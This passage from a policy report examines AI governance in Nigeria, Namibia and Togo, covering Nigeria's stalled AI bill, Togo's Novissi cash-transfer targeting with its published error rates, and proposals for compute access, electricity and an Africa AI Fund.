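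### Objections from Nigerian civil society

In November 2025, thirteen Nigerian organisations asked the National Assembly to pause the main bill. In Accountability Lab Nigeria's *Urgent Call for Further Consultation and Review* (2025), they objected that the bill gives the minister and the regulator broad powers without adequate checks. They also wanted mandatory human rights impact assessments for high-risk AI systems, and public disclosure of those systems.

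The objection about ministerial power seems strong, because the minister would approve the risk levels and publish the yearly report on the law's effects while also promoting the industry and sponsoring government AI products. The complaint about assessments is only partly right. The 2025 text requires "impact assessment measures" in proportion to risk, but it does not require them to cover human rights or require anyone to publish them.

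The groups also worried about the Nigeria Data Exchange, which the bill would create to share data between government agencies. DigiCivic, a digital rights group, warned that it would put a great deal of personal data under ministerial control without independent oversight. But Eleanya (2026), in *Government data silos threaten Nigeria’s AI ambitions*, argued that Nigeria's AI plans could struggle if government data stays in separate silos. An independent supervisor for the exchange would address much of the objection while still letting agencies share data.

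The government's main argument is that Nigeria should regulate AI before its use becomes widespread. TV360 Nigeria's *Nigeria Government Moves to Regulate Artificial Intelligence With New Bill* attributes this view to NITDA's director-general, Kashifu Abdullahi. Senator Shuaib Salisu, the bill's sponsor, conceded in July 2026 that the text "cannot be flawless" and said it would be open to further review.

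### A year of promised dates

The Senate gave the bill its second reading in July 2025, according to Radio Nigeria Kaduna's *Senate passes 4 bills to second reading* (2025). At a public hearing that November, Tijani promised that Tinubu would sign it before the end of the month, according to allAfrica's *Tinubu Will Sign Landmark Digital Bill Into Law This Month* (2025). ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria plans to introduce AI regulations* later put the expected date at the end of March 2026.

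In July 2026 Salisu said the bill was in its third reading and would become law "in the next few weeks", according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). He said the Senate had amended it again to match the UN convention on cybercrime. The new version had 78 pages and sorted AI systems into "about four or five" categories with different requirements.

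By early December there was no public indication that Tinubu had signed the AI bill. The current National Assembly's term ends in June 2027, and many of its members will spend the coming weeks campaigning. An earlier AI bill, from 2021, never passed. Nigeria has been early to draft AI legislation but does not yet have an AI law.

The delay may already be harming patients. allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026), an analysis by Adetokunbo Abiola, cites research on screening tools that missed 1,247 tuberculosis cases and misclassified 342 high-risk pregnancies, and that research linked 186 preventable deaths to AI errors. Attributing a death to a screening tool is hard without knowing what the clinic would have done without it. Abiola also reports that the tools' makers had registered them as "wellness" apps rather than medical devices. The medicines regulator might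 be able to close that gap without waiting for the bill.

### Why a law could do more than a seat

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to pregnant women who write in Hausa, one of Nigeria's main languages. On the Commission, Tijani could ask the executives from Google and Microsoft to look into it. Under the bill, NITDA could demand the company's results from testing the chatbot in Hausa, and the company would have to respond even if no other Commissioner cared about the issue. If the company had no results, NITDA could require an audit, and if the danger was serious, it could suspend the chatbot.

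Other countries could benefit too. Hausa is also the most widely spoken language in Niger, which has no Commissioner and far fewer internet users than Nigeria. Once a company had improved its Hausa answers for Nigeria, it could offer the same version in Niger at very little cost.

Nigeria has already enforced its existing laws against a large technology company. Its consumer protection regulator fined Meta US$220 million in 2024 over its treatment of Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, but kept both available there.

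The law and the seat could also reinforce each other. Executives have more reason to listen to a minister who will approve Nigeria's risk levels than to one without that power. But the commission's meetings would also give them a good opportunity to lobby him, with almost nobody from civil society present.

The bill has not become law, and this power would be limited even if it did. Nigeria's market has many people but relatively little money. Most Nigerians who use chatbots probably use free versions, and a company with little revenue in the country would risk a fine of only ₦10 million. A suspension would be a stronger threat, but it would also take the chatbot away from students and small businesses that rely on it.

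The law's reach abroad is also uncertain. In the 2025 text, the clause on who must comply covers companies "within or outside Nigeria" that provide services such as digital signatures, but its line about AI does not repeat those words. Salisu's description in July suggested a wider reach, so the amended version may be clearer. In any case, a company with no office or bank account in Nigeria would be hard to fine.

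Enforcement may be the most serious problem. Nigeria's Data Protection Act already gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a computer. Where the law allows exceptions, they can ask for a human to intervene. Yet the country's data protection commission found that many organisations disregard the requirement for human involvement, a practice it called "quite notorious in credit scoring", according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026). Abiola describes a mother of three, Angela Olusola, who could not buy food after an automated fraud check froze her bank account for two to three days. A right to human review would have helped her only if someone at the bank had reviewed the case the same day.

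NITDA would need staff who can test a model and recognise when its maker gives a misleading answer. That may be hard in Nigeria, where, by NITDA's own analysis, more than 56 per cent of government IT projects fail to meet expectations.

The law also would not give Nigeria the infrastructure it lacks. NITDA could not order Amazon to build a data centre in Kano, for example. Tijani would need to persuade Amazon, and the Commission gives him a chance to try.

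### The National AI Trust

On 12 June 2026 in London, Tijani presented his plans for a National AI Trust. ITPulse's *Nigeria launches National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025) had announced the Trust 16 months earlier, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* dates its adoption to 4 February 2025. According to iAfrica, the Trust is supposed to raise money for AI, direct investment to important sectors of the economy and encourage its responsible use.

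The Nigeria AI Trust's structure and funding remain undecided. After London, the organisers held meetings in Lagos on 29 July and Abuja on 4 August. CcHUB's *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust* describes the Trust as a new independent body under a presidential directive and lists four questions for the meetings: how it could bring about change, last in law, be financially independent, and select people legitimately. These are sensible questions, but until they are answered, most of what one would need to know about the Trust is missing. No budget, board or founding statute had appeared publicly by early December.

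CcHUB leads the research and design, with support from the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity. Tijani co-founded CcHUB and used to run it, so the government should explain how it chose the organisation. There is no evidence of anything improper, and few Nigerian organisations know the technology sector as well. But a body meant to be independent of the minister would have a stronger start if someone without ties to him designed it.

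In the September analysis for allAfrica, Glory Chidera Madueke asks who would oversee AI in public services and wants the law to assign that power clearly. If NITDA audits a government chatbot and finds it unsafe while the Trust is seeking money to expand it, someone must have the final say.

Tijani said the Trust will outlast the present government if it can "demonstrate impact and show its value", according to the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria’s AI Trust Vision at Warwick Business School*. That seems optimistic with an election so close. A statute would protect the Trust better than a directive, which a new president could drop before the Trust has had time to show results.

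Tijani also said in London that Africa needs representation in AI, with "participation beyond the US and the West", because AI systems have to work in many different contexts. He does not seem to have made any prominent statement about the Commission itself. The London remark is consistent with a seat on it but does not show what Nigeria wants from the other Commissioners.

### Fibre, training and a Nigerian language model

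According to Jeremiah, Tijani listed five foundations in a November speech that a country needs to benefit from AI: connectivity, computing and data infrastructure, data, skills and research, and policy and institutions. He said government can invest in these, but businesses have to build the growth on them. Nigeria has programmes for most of the five, at very different stages.

The largest is a plan to lay 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable for US$2 billion. Jeremiah reports that Nigeria "was investing" that sum, but in June the ministry said Tijani was still working to raise it. The best measure of progress would be the kilometres of cable in service. Abiola reports 148.2 million internet subscriptions, equal to 68.3 per cent of the population, but fewer people are online because many Nigerians have more than one SIM card.

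The training programme is meant to teach technical skills to three million people. It began in 2023 with a first group of 30,000, and it is unclear how close it has come to its target. Even a reliable total would not be enough to judge the programme, because it would count someone who took a short online course in data analysis the same as someone who spent a year learning to adapt language models, and only the second person would help much with a Hausa medical chatbot.

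Nigeria has made more progress on languages. Jeremiah reports that it has developed a government-backed language model that can communicate in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Ibibio and Nigerian-accented English. In September 2025, the ministry released an open version built on Meta's Llama model, which developers can use without paying a foreign company for every question. Building on Llama was a cheap way to get a working product, and it spared Nigeria from training a large model from scratch, which would have taken far more computing power than the country has.

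In May 2026 the government introduced GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant that helps people find public services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The company Publica AI built it with the ministry, the national AI centre and Meta, which has no seat on the Commission. Voice matters because many Nigerians who speak Hausa well do not read it easily. The ministry could make the project much more useful to others by publishing how often GovGuide's answers are right in each language. It could then show Google and Microsoft these measurements when asking for theirs.

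Some Nigerians think the effort is premature in a country with unreliable electricity and struggling schools. Tijani replied, in TechCabal's *Nigeria’s tech minister Bosun Tijani says AI will transform Nigeria*, that if you are visionary, "there's absolutely no way you focus on weaker problems". This is a poor answer about electricity, since data centres and phones both need it. He gave a better answer in the same interview when he said that AI models contain little information about Africa and that Nigerians could build a business by supplying the missing data. Recording and checking Hausa speech takes far less power than training a large model, and Nigeria can do it while it repairs the grid.

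The Commission could help Nigeria most directly with computing power. Tijani said in November that the government was setting up shared capacity for researchers. He could ask Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia to add a fixed number of computing hours each year, which universities in neighbouring countries could also use.

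## Namibia and Togo, two small states with seats

Namibia, with about three million people, is an even smaller market for AI companies than Togo. The two countries' combined annual GDP is less than Nvidia's quarterly revenue. Their regulators also have little power over the mobile operators on the Commission, because none of those companies owns a main network in either country.

The two governments have experience to offer. Namibian diplomats helped negotiate one of the UN's largest recent agreements. In 2020 Togo used AI to choose which poor villagers would receive cash, and researchers have measured the results unusually well.

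### Emma Theofelus and Namibia's unfinished AI policy

Emma Theofelus joined Namibia's information and communication technology ministry as deputy minister in 2020, aged 23, and has led it since 2024. Her ministry is drafting an AI law, but the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST) is writing the national AI strategy, so Theofelus does not control all of Namibia's AI policy.

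In *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration*, Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026) wrote that Namibia had no AI strategy yet but was preparing one. All three work for the NCRST, which had by then completed a readiness assessment with UNESCO and the education ministry. The main obstacles were a lack of regulation, usable data, expertise and infrastructure, along with low public awareness. On 23 September 2026 the NCRST opened a National AI Institute organised around four gaps from the assessment, as Whitehead reported in *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (2026). The strategy does not seem to have been published yet.

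Namibia's AI law is also moving slowly. In June 2025 the Speaker of the National Assembly listed a draft AI bill among the laws the country was developing, according to The Brief's *Namibia finalising AI, data security laws* (2025). allAfrica's *Namibia* (2025) reported that Theofelus told parliament that September that an AI Act was in development, and that a ministry director said a draft existed. The bill does not seem to have reached parliament since.

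Namibia may adopt a smaller measure before an AI law. In October 2026 the cabinet told Theofelus's ministry and the prime minister's office to write an internal policy on how civil servants may use AI, according to Shiimi's *Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants* (2026). The policy could settle everyday questions, such as whether a clinic clerk may paste a patient's file into a chatbot. That question is pressing because, as of early 2026, Namibia had no comprehensive data protection law. The ministry is working on a data protection bill and a cybercrime bill as well as the AI bill, which is a lot for a small ministry because all three are complicated. The data protection bill should probably come first, since an AI law would have to build on it.

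Theofelus made her fullest public statement on AI governance in that speech to parliament in September 2025, replying to an opposition member who complained that no law covered the government's own use of AI. She said the ministry was committed to an approach based on human rights and was drawing on UNESCO's ethics recommendation, the AU's continental AI strategy and model laws from southern Africa's regional bloc. Borrowing saves a small ministry a lot of drafting, but the regional model laws are more than a decade old, so they offer little guidance on chatbots.

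Theofelus does not appear to have said publicly what Namibia wants from the Commission.

### Internet and electricity in Namibia

Namibia is better connected than most of Africa. About 64 per cent of its people used the internet in early 2025, and 3G signals reached about 93 per cent, according to figures that Peters and colleagues cite. As in the rest of Africa, many people within reach of a signal do not use the internet; in Namibia they make up more than a quarter of the population.

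Electricity is a more basic problem. According to recent World Bank estimates, somewhat over half of Namibians have access to it, and the share is much lower in rural areas. More Namibians therefore seem to use the internet than have power at home, presumably because they charge their phones elsewhere. A nurse in a village without electricity can use an AI assistant on a charged phone, but a school there cannot run a computer room.

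In 2023, 693 of Namibia's 2,004 schools had no internet connection. That is a good size of problem to bring to the Commission. Amazon, for example, is building a satellite internet network, and satellites suit a country where the next village may be 50 kilometres away. Theofelus could ask Amazon's chief executive to quote a price for connecting the schools that are still offline, and publish a list of them so that anyone could check progress a year later. She would also need to know which of them have electricity.

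### Namibia's UN diplomacy

Namibia has long been more active at the UN than its size suggests. It held the presidency of the Security Council in October 2000, when the Council adopted its first resolution on women, peace and security. More recently, Namibia and Germany led the negotiations on the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The pact contains 56 actions on subjects ranging from peace to development finance. Leading such negotiations means drafting the text and revising it in response to objections until it can pass.

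Munga notes that the Pact's annex on technology, the Global Digital Compact, prescribed both the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. Zambia and Sweden led the talks on the annex. The UN's current work on AI therefore stems partly from texts that two African states helped to steer. Governments that lead a negotiation are supposed to be neutral, so neither state could simply write in its own wishes, but both proposed the wording to which everyone else had to respond.

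This skill could help with the Commission's calls to action. ITU's staff will draft them, and would probably welcome a Commissioner who brought wording that others had already agreed to. The people with this skill are in Namibia's foreign ministry, so Theofelus might bring one of them to Geneva. The skill has limits, though, because a company can agree to any wording and then do nothing.

Namibia's officials have a fairly consistent position to argue for. In June 2026 the justice minister, Fillemon Wise Immanuel, told the International Labour Conference that a public institution had retrained workers affected by digital change instead of dismissing them. "Technology does not determine outcomes. Policies and institutions do," he said, according to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026). In October his ministry argued at an OECD event that AI in courts must stay under human control, as Whitehead reported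 in *‘Responsibility Cannot Be Delegated to an Algorithm,’ Namibian Justice Official Tells OECD* (2026).

President Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah also focused on jobs when she met the Chinese technology company Huawei in July. She urged it to help create work for Namibians as the country adopts AI, according to Kangootui's *Nandi-Ndaitwah pushes AI jobs in Huawei talks* (2026). Like Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic, the meeting did not depend on the Commission, where Huawei has no seat.

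### Cina Lawson and Novissi

Cina Lawson has run Togo's digital policy since 2010. She previously worked for the World Bank, the equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent and Orange, whose chief executive is now also a Commissioner. Her best-known project is Novissi, a Covid-era cash-transfer scheme whose name means "solidarity" in Ewe. *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2021), a working paper by the scheme's researchers, thanks Lawson first among their partners in Togo.

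The government launched Novissi on 8 April 2020, about a month after Togo's first Covid cases. People registered by dialling a code, which worked on the most basic phone, and received the money through mobile payments. In the first phase, men working informally in and around Lomé, the capital, received about US$20 a month and women US$22.50. The government paid roughly 510,000 people over three months.

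Togo had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. For the first phase the government used the occupations listed in the voter register. That made sense in a capital where the lockdown had stopped market traders from working, but it was a bad way to find the poorest people in the countryside. For a rural phase later in 2020, the government worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, and with a group of university researchers. They chose the recipients in four steps:

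1. The researchers took estimates of wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square of Togo, which a machine-learning model had produced from satellite images. They averaged these for each canton, the smallest administrative unit, and the scheme was limited to the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons.
2. In September 2020 the national statistics institute surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone, drawn from people who seemed to live in those cantons. The researchers used the answers about households and possessions to estimate how poor each person was.
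3. They matched the answers to the same people's phone records and trained a second model to recognise the patterns that went with poverty. As the researchers explained in The Conversation, richer and poorer people differ in how they call and text, and in the data plans they use.
4. The model then estimated the poverty of other subscribers, whom nobody had interviewed. People from the 100 cantons who registered and fell below a cut-off received the money.

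### How often the method was wrong

*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) compared this method with the alternatives. The rural scheme could pay only 29 per cent of people in the eligible cantons, so the paper estimated how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method would have missed. It also simulated a national scheme, using a household survey from 2018 and 2019.

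| Way of choosing recipients | Poorest people missed, rural scheme | Poorest people missed, simulated national scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
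| The poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Register of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Register with a ten-question poverty score | No data | 40% |
| Register with a detailed poverty formula | No data | 37% |

The phone method misses more than half of the poorest people, but most of the alternatives available in 2020 were worse. In a group of 1,000 phone users from the eligible cantons, of whom 290 are the poorest, the phone method would find about 136 of those 290, choosing by prefecture about 113, and a lottery about 87. The first phase's rule was reasonable for Lomé, but in these cantons it would have done worse than a lottery.

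Every method pays the same number of people, so for each poor person it misses, the payment goes to someone less poor. About half of the phone method's payments would therefore have gone to people outside the poorest 29 per cent. Many of them were poor too, since more than half of Togo's population lived below the international poverty line.

A full and recent social registry would have done better, as the last three rows of the national column show. The phone method's exclusion errors were 9 to 35 per cent higher than those of the registry methods. With the detailed formula, Togo would have missed 37 per cent of the poorest people instead of 50. The 37 per cent is probably too low, because it assumes that the formula is perfectly up to date, and real ones get less accurate every year. Still, the researchers present phone data as a supplement to registries rather than a replacement, for use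 in emergencies and in places where the ordinary data is missing or old.

The phone model also goes out of date. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, its precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which removed most of its advantage over choosing by area. A government that wanted to use the method again would need to pay for a new survey first.

The rural results are also somewhat uncertain. The phone survey did not measure consumption, so the researchers had to judge each method against a poverty estimate that explained only about half of the differences in consumption. The phone model had been trained on the same estimate, which may have helped it in the comparison.

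### People without phones

The percentages above cover only people who had a phone or lived in a household with one. In the 2018–2019 survey, 65 per cent of Togolese adults had their own phone. In rural areas, 71 per cent of men had one, but only 33 per cent of women did.

The researchers found that the model was not systematically more likely to miss women than men. That is reassuring about the model, but it does not cover the two-thirds of rural women without a phone of their own. An audit of the algorithm alone could therefore have passed Novissi as fair.

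Sharing phones was a partial remedy. Several people could register from one phone if each had a SIM card, and 77 per cent of rural households had at least one phone. But a woman who bought a new SIM card to register had no calling history, so the model could not score her. About 27 per cent of registrations did not match any phone records, probably because people had registered with SIM cards that were new or rarely used.

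Registration lost more people than the algorithm did. About 40 per cent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. Out of 100 of the poorest voters, about 40 would have tried, 29 would have succeeded, and the model would have picked 14. This estimate is rough because it treats the losses as independent, although they overlap. A better model could at most have doubled the 14, because only 29 would have registered. Sending people to villages to register residents in person might have helped more, though that was difficult during a pandemic.

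Privacy is a separate objection. The two mobile operators handed over records of their customers' phone use, which can reveal where people go and whom they call. In August 2020, between Novissi's two phases, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab reported that someone had targeted a Togolese bishop, a priest and two opposition figures with the spyware Pegasus. There is no evidence that anyone misused the Novissi data, but a Togolese critic of the government could reasonably want to know who may see such records and when they are deleted.

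### What Novissi could offer the Commission

Novissi is a useful model for the Commission's AI Impact area because researchers compared it with what the government would otherwise have done, published the error rates and counted the people it could not reach. The Commissioners could ask for the same evidence from any project they endorse. For example, a company presenting a medical chatbot for rural clinics would have to state how often the chatbot is wrong, how often the clinic was wrong without it, and how many patients it cannot serve.

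Lawson could also propose that MTN, Orange, Vodafone and Bharti, which hold phone records in many African countries, agree in advance on who may use the records in an emergency, what must be removed from them first, and when the copies must be deleted. After a flood there is little time to negotiate access. National laws would still apply, and some governments should probably not get the data at all. Every such scheme would also need a way for people without phones to register.

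Novissi is six years old and its models were much simpler than today's chatbots, so its value now is not in its technology. Togo has been building a biometric identity system and a social registry with World Bank support. If it finishes them, it should be able to rely less on phone records in the next crisis.

### Togo's current strategy and its 50 languages

Togo now has a national AI strategy, and its most visible project concerns languages. The government announced the project at the July 2026 summit in Geneva. The partners are Togo AI Lab, the African data-science platform Zindi and the Togolese company Umbaji, according to allAfrica's *Togo* (2026). They aim to collect at least 50 hours of checked speech and 6,000 pairs of translated sentences in each of 50 national languages. None of the three has a seat on the Commission.

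The project, called Voix du Togo ("Voices of Togo"), started on 2 October and is due to last three years. A one-month pilot covered Ewe, Kabiyè and Moba, and the other 47 languages are to follow, according to allAfrica's *De Lomé à Séoul, un mois d'octobre décisif pour le numérique togolais* (2026). Volunteers read, translate and check sentences online, supervised by linguists. Developers will then compete to train models, which the government plans to use in public services, for example to let a patient describe symptoms to a nurse who speaks another language. The allAfrica article is sponsored content and favourable to the government, but AfriqueITNews' *Le Togo lance « Voix du Togo » pour entraîner l'IA sur ses langues* (2026) also describes a three-year project to collect speech and translations.

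Fifty hours is very little by the standards of large companies. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech-recognition model, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio. But developers can adapt an existing model to a new language with far less, and a small, carefully checked collection is enough to test a model. Some of the 50 languages have no alphabet, so the first task is to write them down.

The project may also repeat Novissi's main weakness. People who can read and have internet access will find it easiest to contribute online, so the recordings could include few older women from villages. A speech model trained on these recordings might then work worst for the patients who most need an interpreter. The organisers could reduce this risk by recording people in markets and clinics, and by publishing the age, sex and home region of the speakers.

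Togo's other recent projects are more ordinary. Togonews (2026) reported that the national digital observatory added an assistant in October that answers questions about its statistics. The same month, Togo signed an agreement with Huawei on energy, transport and customs, and gained access to images from Kyrgyzstan's first national satellite, which it plans to use to monitor crops and droughts. Like Namibia, Togo is dealing with companies and governments that have no seat on the Commission.

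### Can they influence the large companies?

Togo has more than three times as many people as Namibia, but Namibians are on average about four times as rich, so neither is clearly the more attractive market. Togo has more experience running an AI system for a large number of people, while Namibia has more experience getting governments to agree.

Both governments probably employ few AI specialists, though the exact numbers are unclear. Togo relied on foreign universities for Novissi. Namibia has only recently started its first bachelor's degree in AI, at the Namibia University of Science and Technology, with money from the central bank. Peters and colleagues describe research grants of more than one million Namibian dollars (roughly US$60,000) as large, but US$60,000 would buy only one or two of Nvidia's best chips. Microsoft could assign more people to one Commission meeting than either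 ministry could have working on AI all year.

Acting alone, neither minister is likely to change a company's position on subjects such as chip prices. They could act with other governments, but even a group of small states would be a minor customer.

A request that takes little effort to fulfil is more likely to succeed, especially if the minister has already done most of the work. Voix du Togo could make this possible, and its first phase is due to end around May 2027, probably shortly before the next summit. If Lawson brought 500 checked medical questions in Ewe, Google and Microsoft could run them through their chatbots in an afternoon and would find it awkward to refuse in front of the other Commissioners. Even if the companies did nothing about bad scores, Togo's health ministry would know which chatbot to avoid, and Ghana, where millions of people also speak Ewe, could use the same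 questions.

Small countries are also convenient places for trials. A company could test an AI service in every clinic in Namibia much sooner than in every clinic in Nigeria, and it may need to convince only one or two ministries. That gives Theofelus and Lawson something to bargain with, if they set conditions before the trial starts. The company should have to publish the results even if they are bad, and keep the service running for an agreed time if they are good. Otherwise the clinics could lose the service as soon as the company has finished its test.

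## Jane Munga's proposals for what the Commission should do for Africa

Theofelus and Lawson would have more influence on the companies if they made the same requests as Kagame, Tijani and the AU's Lerato Mataboge. Munga proposed something similar in her Tech Policy Press article of 28 July 2026 and set out five issues on which the Commission could help Africa.

Munga studies African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and previously advised the Kenyan government. According to her Carnegie staff profile, *Jane Munga*, she is also a senior adviser on the International AI Safety Report and a member of the ITU advisory body on submarine cables that Tijani co-chairs.

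The Commission, the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and ITU's long-running forum on the information society all met in Geneva in July, with overlapping agendas. Munga asks what the Commission can deliver that the others cannot. She points to its membership, which puts five African policymakers in a small group with MTN, Orange, Vodafone and many other companies. She wants the African members to coordinate around shared priorities and use them to shape the Commission's agenda. They could start from the priorities that African governments have already agreed on in two documents.

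### The AU strategy and the Africa Declaration

African Union ministers adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. Its five focus areas are using AI's benefits, building capabilities, reducing risks, encouraging investment, and cooperation. These contain fifteen action areas, ranging from technical standards to support for start-ups. Munga highlights four priority sectors: agriculture, health, education and climate change.

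The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. The first two years are for groundwork such as national strategies and fundraising, a review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. The Commission next meets in 2027, the year of the review. Mataboge's office led the drafting of the strategy, so she could tell the other Commissioners which parts are behind schedule.

In the strategy, the AU also said it would organise common African positions before major global events. It attributed Africa's limited presence in AI talks to a lack of information about meetings, a shortage of technical expertise and travel costs.

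The second document is the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, from the April 2025 summit in Kigali. According to the text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ministers and officials from 52 countries signed it, along with the AU and Smart Africa. All four African governments on the Commission are on the list. The only African UN members missing from it are Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The signatories made commitments in seven areas:

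- **Talent:** new school and university courses, stronger PhD programmes and an African scientific panel on AI
- **Data:** open African datasets in fields such as health and farming
- **Compute:** regional data centres joined by a fast network, with affordable access for universities and start-ups
- **Market:** an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, and help for companies that want to sell across borders
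- **Investment:** a US$60 billion Africa AI Fund
- **Governance:** national policies in line with the AU strategy, and rules for moving data between countries
- **Institutions:** an Africa AI Council

These priorities have wide support, but they are too many for a body that meets once a year. The Declaration sets no deadlines, and its only numerical target is the US$60 billion. The African Commissioners would still have to pick one or two items and turn them into requests that a company could accept or refuse.

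### Computing power

On the AI divide, Munga writes that Africa holds under 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity and that only 5 per cent of its AI talent can get the compute they need.

Other sources support the data centre figure, although their estimates vary. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push*, reports an industry association's estimate that Africa has 0.6 per cent of global capacity, with 360 megawatts (MW) in operation. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* (2026) cites about 500 MW from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, and calls this 1 per cent. It would be 0.4 per cent of the newspaper's own global figure of about 122,000 MW.

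The share is unlikely to rise soon. The association counted another 238 MW under construction in Africa and 656 MW planned, which would bring the total to about 1,250 MW if companies build all of it. TechAfrica News (2026) reports a similar projection for 2030, roughly three times today's capacity, but also reports that world capacity is expected to quadruple. Africa could therefore triple its capacity and still lose a quarter of its share. For this reason, the share is a poor target for the Commission, and it would be more useful to compare capacity with what Africans need, which AlgeriaTech puts at 2,000 MW by 2030, citing the consultancy McKinsey.

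The 5 per cent figure comes from Tsado and Lee (2024), *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power*. They analysed how 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, now a partner in Voix du Togo, got their computing power. One per cent had AI chips in their own offices. Another 4 per cent could pay to use chips over the internet, mostly on budgets of about US$1,000 a month. The rest used ordinary laptops or Colab, a free Google service with usage limits. Tsado and Lee wrote that a start-up in a rich country could adjust a model every 30 minutes, while an African one might wait up to six days.

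This figure covers the users of one platform, which Lee founded, and it is two years old. The World Economic Forum (2025) repeated it last December, and there seems to be no newer measurement.

According to AlgeriaTech, McKinsey estimates that building enough data centres for 2030 would cost at least US$10 billion. But the World Economic Forum estimates that African researchers and small companies lack only about 7 million GPU hours for training models over three years. (A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip.) At US$3 an hour, those would cost US$21 million.

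Amazon, Google and Microsoft could easily cover that between them. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) already reports the distribution of 1.5 million GPU hours with the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, plus credits from Amazon and Microsoft. If those hours count towards the 7 million, they close just over a fifth of the gap. But the 7 million estimate is probably low, because more people would train models if they could afford to. The African Commissioners could ask for the remaining 5.5 million hours by a fixed date, and repeating Tsado and Lee's analysis afterwards would show whether the 5 per cent figure had changed.

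### Electricity

Munga also cites a World Bank estimate, probably for 2023, that only 53 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have electricity. ESMAP's *Access to Electricity*, a chapter of a report that the World Bank (2026) and other agencies released in June, puts the number without electricity there at 563 million in 2024, which implies an access rate of around 56 per cent in a region of about 1.3 billion people. AFREC's *Africa Sustainable Development Goal 7 Report* (2026) gives a rate of 61 per cent for the whole continent in 2023, which is higher mainly because nearly everyone in North Africa has electricity.

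The World Bank and the African Development Bank (AfDB) plan to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030. Even if they succeed and the population stops growing, more than 260 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa will still be without it.

The Commission has little to offer on electricity. None of the Commissioners runs an electricity company, and only Mataboge has energy in her title. A data centre can help finance a power station by promising to buy its output for 20 years, so Amazon or MTN could support a solar plant that also supplied nearby towns. But where power is already short, a data centre could leave less for everyone else. An African energy minister would want the contract to specify who loses power first during a shortage.

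### The Africa AI Fund

Funding is a good test of Munga's argument because most of her other proposals depend on it and the Commission has many company leaders. She notes that the US$60 billion fund in the Africa Declaration had yet to take off, and cites the African Development Bank's estimate that Africa's infrastructure funding falls short by US$68 billion to US$100 billion a year.

That estimate covers roads, water, power and communications, not just AI. Africa needs US$130 billion to US$170 billion a year for this infrastructure, and the estimate is the gap between that need and the funding it gets. The AfDB first published it in 2018, before the current rush to build AI data centres, so the real shortfall may be larger.

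The US$60 billion would be a single sum, smaller than the low estimate of one year's shortfall. Spread over ten years, it would come to US$6 billion a year, or 6 to 9 per cent of the annual shortfall. The fund could therefore pay for a lot of computing power, but for little of the road building and reliable power supply that data centres also need.

In January, News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) described the fund as existing largely on paper. It had no binding funding formula or public timetable, and it was unclear how governments, development banks and private investors would split the contributions. By early December there was still no public sign that the fund had a manager or had received any money.

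News Ghana also warns of corruption, since earlier digital projects in Africa have lost money to opaque contracts. A company asked to contribute US$100 million could reasonably want to know who would choose the projects and audit the accounts. As chair of Smart Africa's board, Kagame could push for answers before the next summit.

#### Other pledges

Several smaller efforts exist alongside the fund:

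| Effort | Sum | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | US$1 billion a year for ten years | Preparing to start in five countries |
| Initiative backed by the United Arab Emirates | US$1 billion | Pledged |
| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund | US$10 billion, to anchor a wider US$50 billion | Proposed |
| Moroccan start-up fund | US$256 million | Planned |

The AI 10 Billion Initiative is the most advanced of the continental plans. The AfDB and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched it in Nairobi in February. UNDP (2026) reported in October that the two would extend it to twenty countries by the end of 2027. In each country they plan to look for projects that raise productivity, prepare them for financing and bring in investors.

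UNDP describes this as "orchestrating" US$1 billion a year, which suggests that most of the money would come from others. The expected benefits have also shrunk, from a goal of 40 million jobs in eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) to a contribution to 25 million in the October announcement. The total is still US$10 billion, and there is no public explanation for the change. In *Africa's $10 billion AI bet*, a commentary in a South African newspaper, Mdlokovana (2026) calls the plan necessary but not enough on its own.

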